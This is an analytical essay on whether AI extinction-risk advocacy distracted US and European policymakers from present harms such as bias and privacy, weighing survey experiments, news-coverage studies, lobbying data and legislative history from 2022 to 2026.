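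The American delegation did not accept the organisers' division of labour. On the summit's first day, the same day OMB published its draft rules, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. She acknowledged that AI could help create biological weapons and endanger humanity, then asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an older man off his health plan is not "existential for him". She used the critics' argument about the word "existential" to urge governments to deal with the full range of AI's dangers.

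## Survey experiments and data on public attention

Researchers can test part of the critics' charge by showing warnings about extinction to some people and not to others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this with 10,800 people to learn whether reading about extinction made them worry less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

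### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

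The first study, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. They later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a problem was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

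The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answer. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the table gives p-values that they adjusted for this.

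| Question | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause extinction-type harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
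| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimated effects for present harms were also positive, though only one clearly so. If extinction headlines usually crowded out worry about bias or job losses, most of those seven estimates should be negative.

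The exception is the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This is the largest change in the table and only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it, but its estimate is imprecise. Based on its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The third study also had no British participants, so nobody has repeated the British half of the second study.

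The impact question may not be a good measure. Participants in the third study rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. They rated present harms clearly higher on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction, but that does not rule out a small effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

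People on the safety side welcomed the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it as proof that the distraction claim is false. The post also objected to Hoes's announcement of the result, which had referred to "sci-fi doom", and inferred from the phrase that any bias she had was against the safety side. That inference seems fair, since someone trying to help the extinction campaign would be unlikely to use such a phrase.

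### What random assignment rules out

Simply asking people in 2023 how much they had read about extinction and how much they worried about biased software would not have shown how the reading affected their worry. People who had read more about extinction might well have worried more about bias, because people who follow technology news read about both. They might also have worried less, because people who already found bias boring clicked on stories about killer machines.

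Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read different headlines. With thousands of people in the study, the groups were alike on average in age, politics, interest in technology and earlier worries, as well as in traits that nobody measured. A difference in their answers must therefore come from the headlines or from chance, and the p-values measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The release of ChatGPT cannot explain a difference between the groups, because all of them had lived through it.

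But every group had lived through the extinction campaign. By February 2024 the pause letter was ten months old, and many people in the control group had presumably heard that AI might kill everyone. If the campaign had already drawn their attention away from present harms, it had done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiments measure the effect of five more headlines after a year of such headlines, and they measure it within a single survey, so they can't show what months of coverage would do.

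The experiment also did not test whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms, because the control group was given nothing to read. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may leave out one about tenant screening.

Advocacy groups have run their own tests of which messages move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. They found that concern about AI rises when messages deal with closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They have a practical interest in finding a message that works. If they are right, extinction warnings were a poor way to change public opinion, and any displacement of present harms from the agenda in Washington more likely came through officials and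 their advisers.

### Google searches and Twitter followers

Search data has the advantage of coming from 2023 itself. The forum post that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies on looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards for 14 subjects on the critics' side: four topics (such as copyright and algorithmic bias), five researchers (such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru) and five organisations. The post also covered recent policy and foundation grants. Its author works in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

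Raw search figures rose for most subjects. Between the months after ChatGPT's launch and the period after extinction became big news, searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a figure from its average), for AI ethics by 1.0 and for the AI Now Institute by 0.9. Searches for autonomous weapons, the Alan Turing Institute and Bender fell.

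These changes have the same weakness as counts of hearings, because interest might have risen even more without the extinction campaign. The author tried to get around this with a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. It comes down to two equations:

- H = a × X + b × G + other causes of H
- X = c × G + other causes of X

H is interest in a subject such as copyright, X is interest in extinction risk, and G is interest in AI in general. The key number is *a*, the effect of interest in extinction risk on interest in the other subject. If the model is right, one can estimate *a* by comparing times when general interest in AI was the same but interest in extinction risk differed.

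For copyright, *a* was −0.3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copyright averages 50 on an index of searches, with a standard deviation of 10. If interest in extinction rises by one standard deviation and interest in AI stays the same, the model predicts a copyright score of 47. For the Algorithmic Justice League, *a* was +0.3, so on the same invented scale its predicted score would rise from 50 to 53. Both changes are modest, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations moves a score from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

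The 95% interval, a range of plausible values, runs from −0.44 to −0.10 for copyright and from 0.06 to 0.49 for the League. Of the other 12 subjects, only Bender (+0.4) and AI ethics (−0.1) have intervals that exclude zero. The author named copyright as the one possible case of a present harm losing interest, but AI ethics meets the same standard.

The two clear gains were for a critic and a critics' organisation, while the two clear losses were for subjects that critics care about. Reporters covering the extinction warnings may have asked prominent critics to respond, leading readers to look up Bender without learning more about copyright. This is a guess based on only four results, but it suggests that interest in the critics is a poor proxy for interest in the harms they study.

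All of these estimates assume that the "other causes" in the two equations are unrelated. A cause that affects both sides, called a confounder, would violate this assumption. For example, if artists happened to sue AI companies in weeks when extinction was out of the news, the estimate for copyright would be negative even though neither subject had affected the other. An article that quoted both camps could also increase searches for Bender and for extinction on the same day. The model also assumes that influence runs only one way, but a well-known critic's attack on the pause letter might lead people to search for the letter.

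The author checked the model on five safety advocates, who ought to draw more searches when interest in extinction rises. Four of them did, but the estimate for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in Time magazine for AI development to be shut down, was only +0.1. Taken literally, the estimates mean that extinction news raised searches about Bender four times as much, relative to their usual variation, as searches about the best-known person warning of extinction. This is hard to believe, and it's a good reason not to rely on the copyright figure either. The author also called the results weak evidence because of likely confounders.

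On Twitter, accountability researchers gained followers at least as fast during and after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 as before it, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump around that time or just after. The campaign evidently didn't make them invisible. But they may have won those followers by arguing about extinction, which would have left them less time for issues such as welfare software, so the growth in followers doesn't rule out a diversion of their effort from present harms.

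### How news coverage divided

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classic version of what political scientists call agenda-setting theory, in which newspapers have more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think of them. If extinction stories had filled the papers in 2023, present harms could have received less public attention even if nobody had stopped caring about them.

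*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) contains the largest relevant count. The researchers collected English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify every negative effect of AI that each article mentioned. This left 16,312 articles. They then used the model to sort the effects into categories, and one article could count under several.

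| Kind of risk | All articles | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | not given |

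Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of all articles and privacy in 13.6%, so each got nearly twice as much coverage as existential risk. Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

The categories don't exactly match the two camps. Instructions for chemical weapons count as content safety, and a warning that AI might one day take most jobs counts as societal, although it is a forecast. The sorting was also imprecise. The researchers kept only categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had found, and in a check of 1,060 effects, the model put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. An error of a few percentage points would matter for a category as small as 7%, but it could not make that category the main subject of the news.

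A more serious limit is that the percentages pool almost three years, so extinction could have taken up much more of the coverage in May and June 2023, when senators were first forming their views. The researchers also couldn't collect most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. The newspapers that congressional staff read may have covered AI differently from those in the sample.

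Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, repeated the earlier study for six countries with a different list of risks. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, and right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. Loss of control over AI falls into none of these categories. The study confirms the earlier findings less strongly than one by other researchers would, since the team, the period and much of the method were the same.

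*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers a period closer to the critical months. It compares the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. The share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words of warning became three times as common in sentences about AI.

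Two people independently read 400 sentences that used such language, half from before the launch and half from after, to identify the danger in each. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found a rise from 31% to 67.5%. By the first reader's count, vague threats, such as unexplained "AI risks", rose from 13% to 28% of sentences. The rest of the sentences about danger from AI involved more specific threats, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and their share rose from 22% to 36%. The second reader found a larger increase in specific threats, from 15% to 37%.

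Talk of extinction would probably show up among the vague threats, but specific harms gained at the same time, in a body of news that had grown more than sixfold. Coverage seems to have been expanding across the whole subject. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so they cover the pause letter but miss most of what came next. They also leave out the New York Times and the Washington Post, which charge for access.

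As a small check for the later months, Bruinsma and colleagues hand-sorted 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They judged 31 to be about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential risks, and 32 about neither. Pieces about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT appeared. None of the dozen or so pieces by politicians was about long-term risk. Most of the pieces that were came from academics, though none came from computer scientists. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 pieces, including one whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Her colleagues classified both. The sample is small and Swedish politics differs from American politics, but a team that included a public critic of doomsday talk found fairly little of it.

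The AI industry's own publicity, rather than extinction warnings, may have drawn attention away from present harms. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of British news articles on AI in a 2018 study were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and industry supplied almost twice as many sources as universities did. The study was done long before ChatGPT, but it is consistent with Leach's finding that the industry's promises displaced discussion of present harms in the Senate hearings.

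### From readers to committees

Evidence about readers can only partly test the charge that extinction-risk advocacy diverted attention from present harms, because the charge was mainly about committees. A survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction as high concerns, while a committee with limited time has to choose which to take up.

Warnings about extinction could displace a hearing on present harms without reducing anyone's concern about those harms. A senator might rate the danger of biased software at 7.0 out of 10 and the danger of extinction at 6.9. If headlines like those in the experiments added 0.3 to the second rating, extinction would rank first and get the hearing, though the senator would be as worried about bias as before. A survey would find no distraction even though the hearing on bias had been lost.

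A small shift in ratings can reverse the order of two concerns only if they start out close together. Most participants thought present harms were clearly more likely than existential ones, and a shift of 0.3 would not reverse that. Senators may differ from the public, though, especially if their advisers work on catastrophic risk every day. Hoes and Gilardi judged the distraction claim by the ratings, although the first two studies also asked participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to the choice a committee faces.

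In October 2024, Gilardi published a commentary with four other researchers, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had signed both camps' statements in 2023. According to the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI*, they warned that dominant stories about AI can skew policy agendas and research priorities, often at the expense of less publicised concerns. The headline experiments don't contradict this warning, because they did not measure policy agendas.

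*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, September 2026) makes the same distinction. The review is mainly about why people treat AI systems as if they were human, and it discusses the distraction dispute only in passing. Freire and colleagues think the experiments count against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

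For a better test, researchers could recruit legislative staff who plan hearings and randomly give each one a briefing on extinction risk, present harms, or AI in general, or no briefing. Each staff member would then divide ten hearing days among a list of subjects, which would need to include some unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies. The critics would be right about displacement if the extinction briefing led staff to take days from facial recognition, and wrong if the days came from farm subsidies.

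Congress is probably too small for this study. Suppose the number of days people allotted to present harms had a standard deviation of two. Even if all 100 Senate offices took part, each of the four groups would have only 25, and the study could reliably detect a shift only if it was at least about 1.6 days out of ten. With 400 people in each group, which is feasible only across many state legislatures, it could detect a shift of about 0.4 days. Researchers would also have to follow the offices for about a year to see which hearings took place, since a survey answer doesn't commit an office to holding them.

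Another study could compare congressional offices that got a fellow from the Horizon Institute in 2023 with similar offices that asked for one and did not get one. Fellows have some say in where they go, so the two groups would be less alike than randomly chosen ones. But the bills those offices sponsored and the questions their members asked at hearings are already public.

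## Comparison with the years before and after 2023

If extinction-risk advocacy held back laws on present harms in 2023, those laws should have done better before the campaign began and after it lost influence. Timing alone cannot establish whether the advocacy had this effect, but it does show which obstacles existed before the first open letter.

### The privacy bill that stalled in 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have been the first comprehensive national law on online privacy in the United States. According to Axios' *Online privacy bill faces daunting roadblocks* (2022), it would have required companies to minimise the personal data they collect and banned targeted advertising to children under 17. The bill also covered AI in a section on civil rights, which would have made companies assess the impact of their algorithms (Lenhart, *Welcome to Session 2 of the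 118th US Congress*, 2024).

On 20 July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2. Curi reported in *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* that no comprehensive privacy bill had ever got that far in the House, and that a subcommittee chair hoped the full chamber would vote on it the following week. The full House never voted on the bill.

The main obstacle was preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California already had strong privacy laws and an agency to enforce them. In *Despite historic milestone, US privacy legislation may need tweaks to become law*, Swift and Miller (2022) named two hurdles straight after the committee vote: California's 53 House members, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. One of those House members was Speaker Nancy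 Pelosi, who decided which bills reached the floor. On 1 September, Pelosi praised the committee's work but insisted that California keep "the nation's strongest privacy rights" (quoted in Orrick, *Pelosi cites preemption concerns in federal privacy bill*, 2022).

Cantwell thought the bill too weak. Ten state attorneys general wanted it to be "a federal floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further, according to BCLP's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*. Nearly 50 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups asked Pelosi to accept the compromise anyway. Companies lobbied against some of its details.

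None of these obstacles involved extinction risk, and the bill had been stuck for four months when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Evidently, a protection against present harms could win near-unanimous support in committee and still fail without competition from warnings about extinction. The bill might still have passed in 2023 if lawmakers had resumed work on it.

Lenhart's account makes it look unlikely that extinction-risk advocacy stalled privacy and competition legislation in 2023. She was a congressional staffer that January, almost three months before the pause letter, and already thought the new Congress would make little progress on either issue. The Energy and Commerce Committee had lost more members than any other House committee, and their replacements had to learn the compromises behind a 144-page bill.

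Lenhart describes a kind of displacement in 2023, when privacy, competition and social media policy "struggled for attention" while lawmakers started from scratch on AI. But she attributes it to the novelty of generative AI. Members had read a front-page story in February about a reporter's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Schumer thought the technology was too new for public hearings to be enough. Extinction warnings may have added to that sense of novelty, though they came after the Bing story.

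### Revocation and a law on deepfakes

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty for developers of the largest models and the order's instructions on civil rights, work and privacy. The new administration wanted fewer rules on both extinction risk and present harms, whereas a decline in one would have been expected to help the other if they had simply been competing for the same space. An April 2025 memo told agencies to speed up their use of AI, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it still listed fairness among the risks to manage.

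Congress passed one law on a present harm in spring 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Hardly anyone defends these images, and few companies earn money from them. That may explain the law's passage better than the fading of the 2023 alarm, which critics of extinction talk could cite. A law on hiring software or tenant screening would impose costs on employers and landlords across the country, and Congress had not passed one before the alarm either.

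### The 99 to 1 vote

The House had also approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax bill. The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and two White House technology advisers supported it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

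Senators argued about present harms. Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort with Cantwell and Susan Collins, said that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes and that states were the ones protecting children and performers (Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*). Cantwell warned that a pause could affect state civil rights laws, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' article *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

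Senators agreed less firmly than the margin suggests. Blackburn and Ted Cruz had reportedly agreed on a weaker version of the moratorium just before the vote (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025), and the lopsided result came only after that deal collapsed. The vote also protected state laws without creating a federal one. Still, two years after the extinction statement, concern about children, performers and consumers was strong enough to defeat some of the world's richest companies.

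### A civil rights bill and Colorado's retreat

In December 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act. The bill would stop companies from using discriminatory algorithms in important decisions about people's lives and require tests before and after a system goes into use. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, according to GovExec's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025).

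All the sponsors of the AI Civil Rights Act were Democrats in a Congress that Republicans controlled. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) records no progress in the Senate after the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had also stalled in committee in 2019, before the extinction campaign, and in 2023, during it.

*Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Representative Jayapal's office, lists dozens of endorsers, including the AFL-CIO union federation, the NAACP and Alondra Nelson, but not the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety. Both organizations had said in 2023 that they cared about present harms as well as future ones. The sponsors may not have asked them, but an endorsement would have been an easy way to show that concern.

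Colorado went further than Congress in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement, when it enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination. Two years later it replaced that law with one based mostly on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the US Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

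Musk had signed the pause letter and warned senators about risks to civilization. His company's lawsuit is therefore closer than anything from 2023 to the deflection that critics alleged, in which an industry figure talks about the end of the world while fighting a rule on bias. But xAI did not need extinction warnings to sue, nor has it been eager to explain its work on extreme risks. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the safety framework that xAI published under a California law as "barebones" compared with its competitors'. A general dislike of regulation would explain both the lawsuit and the sparse framework.

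### Both camps and federal preemption

The administration kept trying to override state AI laws after the moratorium failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC opposed each step.

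In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. In return, the bill would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

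This was close to the bargain that accountability researchers had feared: federal rules on extreme dangers in exchange for weaker protection elsewhere. Two safety groups rejected it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would turn the floor that states had built into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that states already did far more for child safety and consumers (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, also compared the draft to a ceiling replacing a floor, and said it traded away civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

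The alliance may depend on how much state law a bill would override. Bullock, a self-described "AI safety guy", thinks most of the safety community would support or tolerate a one-for-one trade, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on the same subject. He opposed the draft because courts would probably read it more broadly. It could then override Colorado's replacement law and some California rules on automated decisions, and block laws that states had not yet written. A one-for-one trade would leave existing civil rights laws in place, but it would use up a rare chance to pass a federal AI law, which was Suresh Venkatasubramanian's worry in 2023.

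Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would preempt only new state duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan proposed going further and letting states keep any law that is more protective.

By late 2026 the leading House bill on AI dealt with catastrophic risk, while the civil rights bill remained in committee. This is the critics' best evidence from the years after 2023. But Trahan's stated reason for supporting the draft was Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. After the announcement, administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously. Advocates had spent years preparing proposals for such a moment, so they may have had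 influence, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of Mythos.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

Public concern about extinction surged again in September 2026, which allowed something like a second test of the displacement claim. On 14 September Schumer requested a classified briefing for all senators on three security questions: tests of powerful models, technology transfers to China and AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026)). Two weeks later Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a select committee to coordinate AI policy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

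On 3 November, voters acted on a different problem, siding with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have favoured the centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Their reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

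These votes show that alarm about extinction can coexist with action on a present harm. They are weaker evidence about Congress, where committees have to choose between subjects. Campaigners usually have to get a measure onto the ballot well before election day, so many of these campaigns must have been under way before September. Some people may also have voted for limits because they wanted to slow AI down.

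After the elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, the contest to lead the Senate showed what senators thought the party should do about AI. A letter of 19 November from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked the two candidates for a plan. It mentioned young people who can't find a first job, rising energy bills and farmers short of water, but also warned of a catastrophic incident and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer, answered with a plan that included independent evaluation of leading companies, liability for developers, affordability near data centres and an older competition bill (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

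Present harms still had a place on the agenda, but Hickenlooper's letter does not mention discrimination, privacy or surveillance, which were central to the 2022 Blueprint. Electoral politics is at least as likely as catastrophic risk to have pushed them out, since almost everyone pays an electricity bill and few people know whether an algorithm rejected their job application. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

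### Europe's two timetables

The European Union offers a comparison outside American politics. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or lending, and separate duties on general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Many of the high-risk duties had been due to start the same day, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

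The rules aimed mainly at present harms were delayed, while those for the most advanced models went ahead. The Commission's stated reasons for the delay were practical and did not depend on extinction risk, although the timing looks like displacement. It said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that some member states had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to cut costs for business, which suited companies that had been asking for relief. The rules for general-purpose models also cover copyright and information about training data, so they are not solely about safety.

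### Corporate lobbying

In the United States, corporate lobbying on AI grew sharply in the same year as the extinction campaign. Public Citizen, a consumer group that shares many of the critics' concerns, searched five years of lobbying disclosures for AI and related subjects such as facial recognition and driverless cars. The table gives the totals from its report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024).

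| Year | Organisations lobbying | Lobbyists hired |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 270 | 1,394 |
| 2020 | 297 | 1,619 |
| 2021 | 262 | 1,535 |
| 2022 | 272 | 1,552 |
| 2023 | 566 | 3,410 |

The last column counts a lobbyist once for each client, and the 2023 figure represents 2,136 people. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 85% of the hirings that year, and unions for about 2%. Technology companies made up only a fifth, because banks, carmakers, hospitals and many others also lobbied.

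*Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent over $10 million on lobbying. The share that went to AI is unknown, but even a twentieth of $10 million would be five times the roughly $100,000 that each of two safety groups spent in the last quarter of 2023.

In *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News, lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's campaign with the lack of AI legislation. Lobbyists have an interest in saying so, but Representative Don Beyer, who has none, said their constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done". The story also quotes a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, who praised the same method of briefing staff without asking for a vote. Safety groups were using the industry's techniques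 on a much smaller budget.

Lobbying is a good explanation for the stalled bills of 2023 and 2024. It is also consistent with the moratorium's defeat in 2025, even though AI lobbying reached a record $130 million that year (Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026)). Passing the moratorium required majorities in both chambers, which is harder for companies to get than the one committee chair or party leader they need to hold up a bill.

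### Parties, the speakership and China

Party division cannot explain the failure of the privacy bill in 2022, since both parties backed it in committee and Democrats then blocked it. It is a better explanation from January 2023, when Republicans took over the House and the main bills on algorithmic bias had only Democratic sponsors in the Senate. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from talks on AI bills. Hickok and Rotenberg, who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, partly blame Schumer's closed forums, which they say kept the public from seeing why new laws were needed. They had already objected to closed meetings in June 2023, before the forums started.

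The House also had no speaker from 3 to 25 October 2023, but this explains very little, because the vacancy lasted three weeks of a two-year Congress and did not affect the Senate. IAPP reported that House business had come to a standstill while members dealt with funding bills and the election of a new speaker, but committees kept working. On 18 October two House hearings covered AI, and at one of them Emily Bender, a leading critic of extinction talk, explained how better documentation of training data could reduce bias.

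Concern about competition with China has lasted much longer. Lawmakers at the hearing with Bender were especially concerned about it, and supporters of the moratorium argued in 2025 that a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up. The moratorium still lost by 98 votes. Where the argument does persuade lawmakers, it should weaken support for strict rules of any kind, whether on hiring software or on giant models. It is therefore a better explanation of why neither camp got a major federal law than of any advantage one camp had over the other.

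### Why the dates cannot isolate one cause

A comparison of 2022 with 2023 can't separate the extinction campaign's effect from those of other changes that happened around the same time. Between November 2022 and June 2023, the campaign began, but OpenAI also released ChatGPT, Republicans took the House, Pelosi gave up the speakership, a key committee lost experienced members, and companies hired more lobbyists. Comparing 2023 with later years doesn't isolate the campaign's effect either, because a new president took office in 2025 and the campaign never really stopped. Safety groups kept lobbying, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risk.

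Federal AI laws are also too rare for a decline to be visible. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. As a hypothetical example, suppose a broad law on algorithmic bias had a 20% chance of passing in the 118th Congress and the extinction campaign cut this to 5%. The campaign would have done serious harm, but the most likely result would be no law in either case.

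A better test would track bills on present harms from AI alongside bills that face similar opponents but have nothing to do with AI, such as limits on what data brokers may sell. If the AI bills began to lag behind the others in the spring of 2023, lobbying in general or a change of party control would be a poor explanation, because both groups faced those. The test would still miss some displacement, because the same committees handle both kinds of bill. If work on extinction risk took up the committees' time, both groups would have slowed down together.
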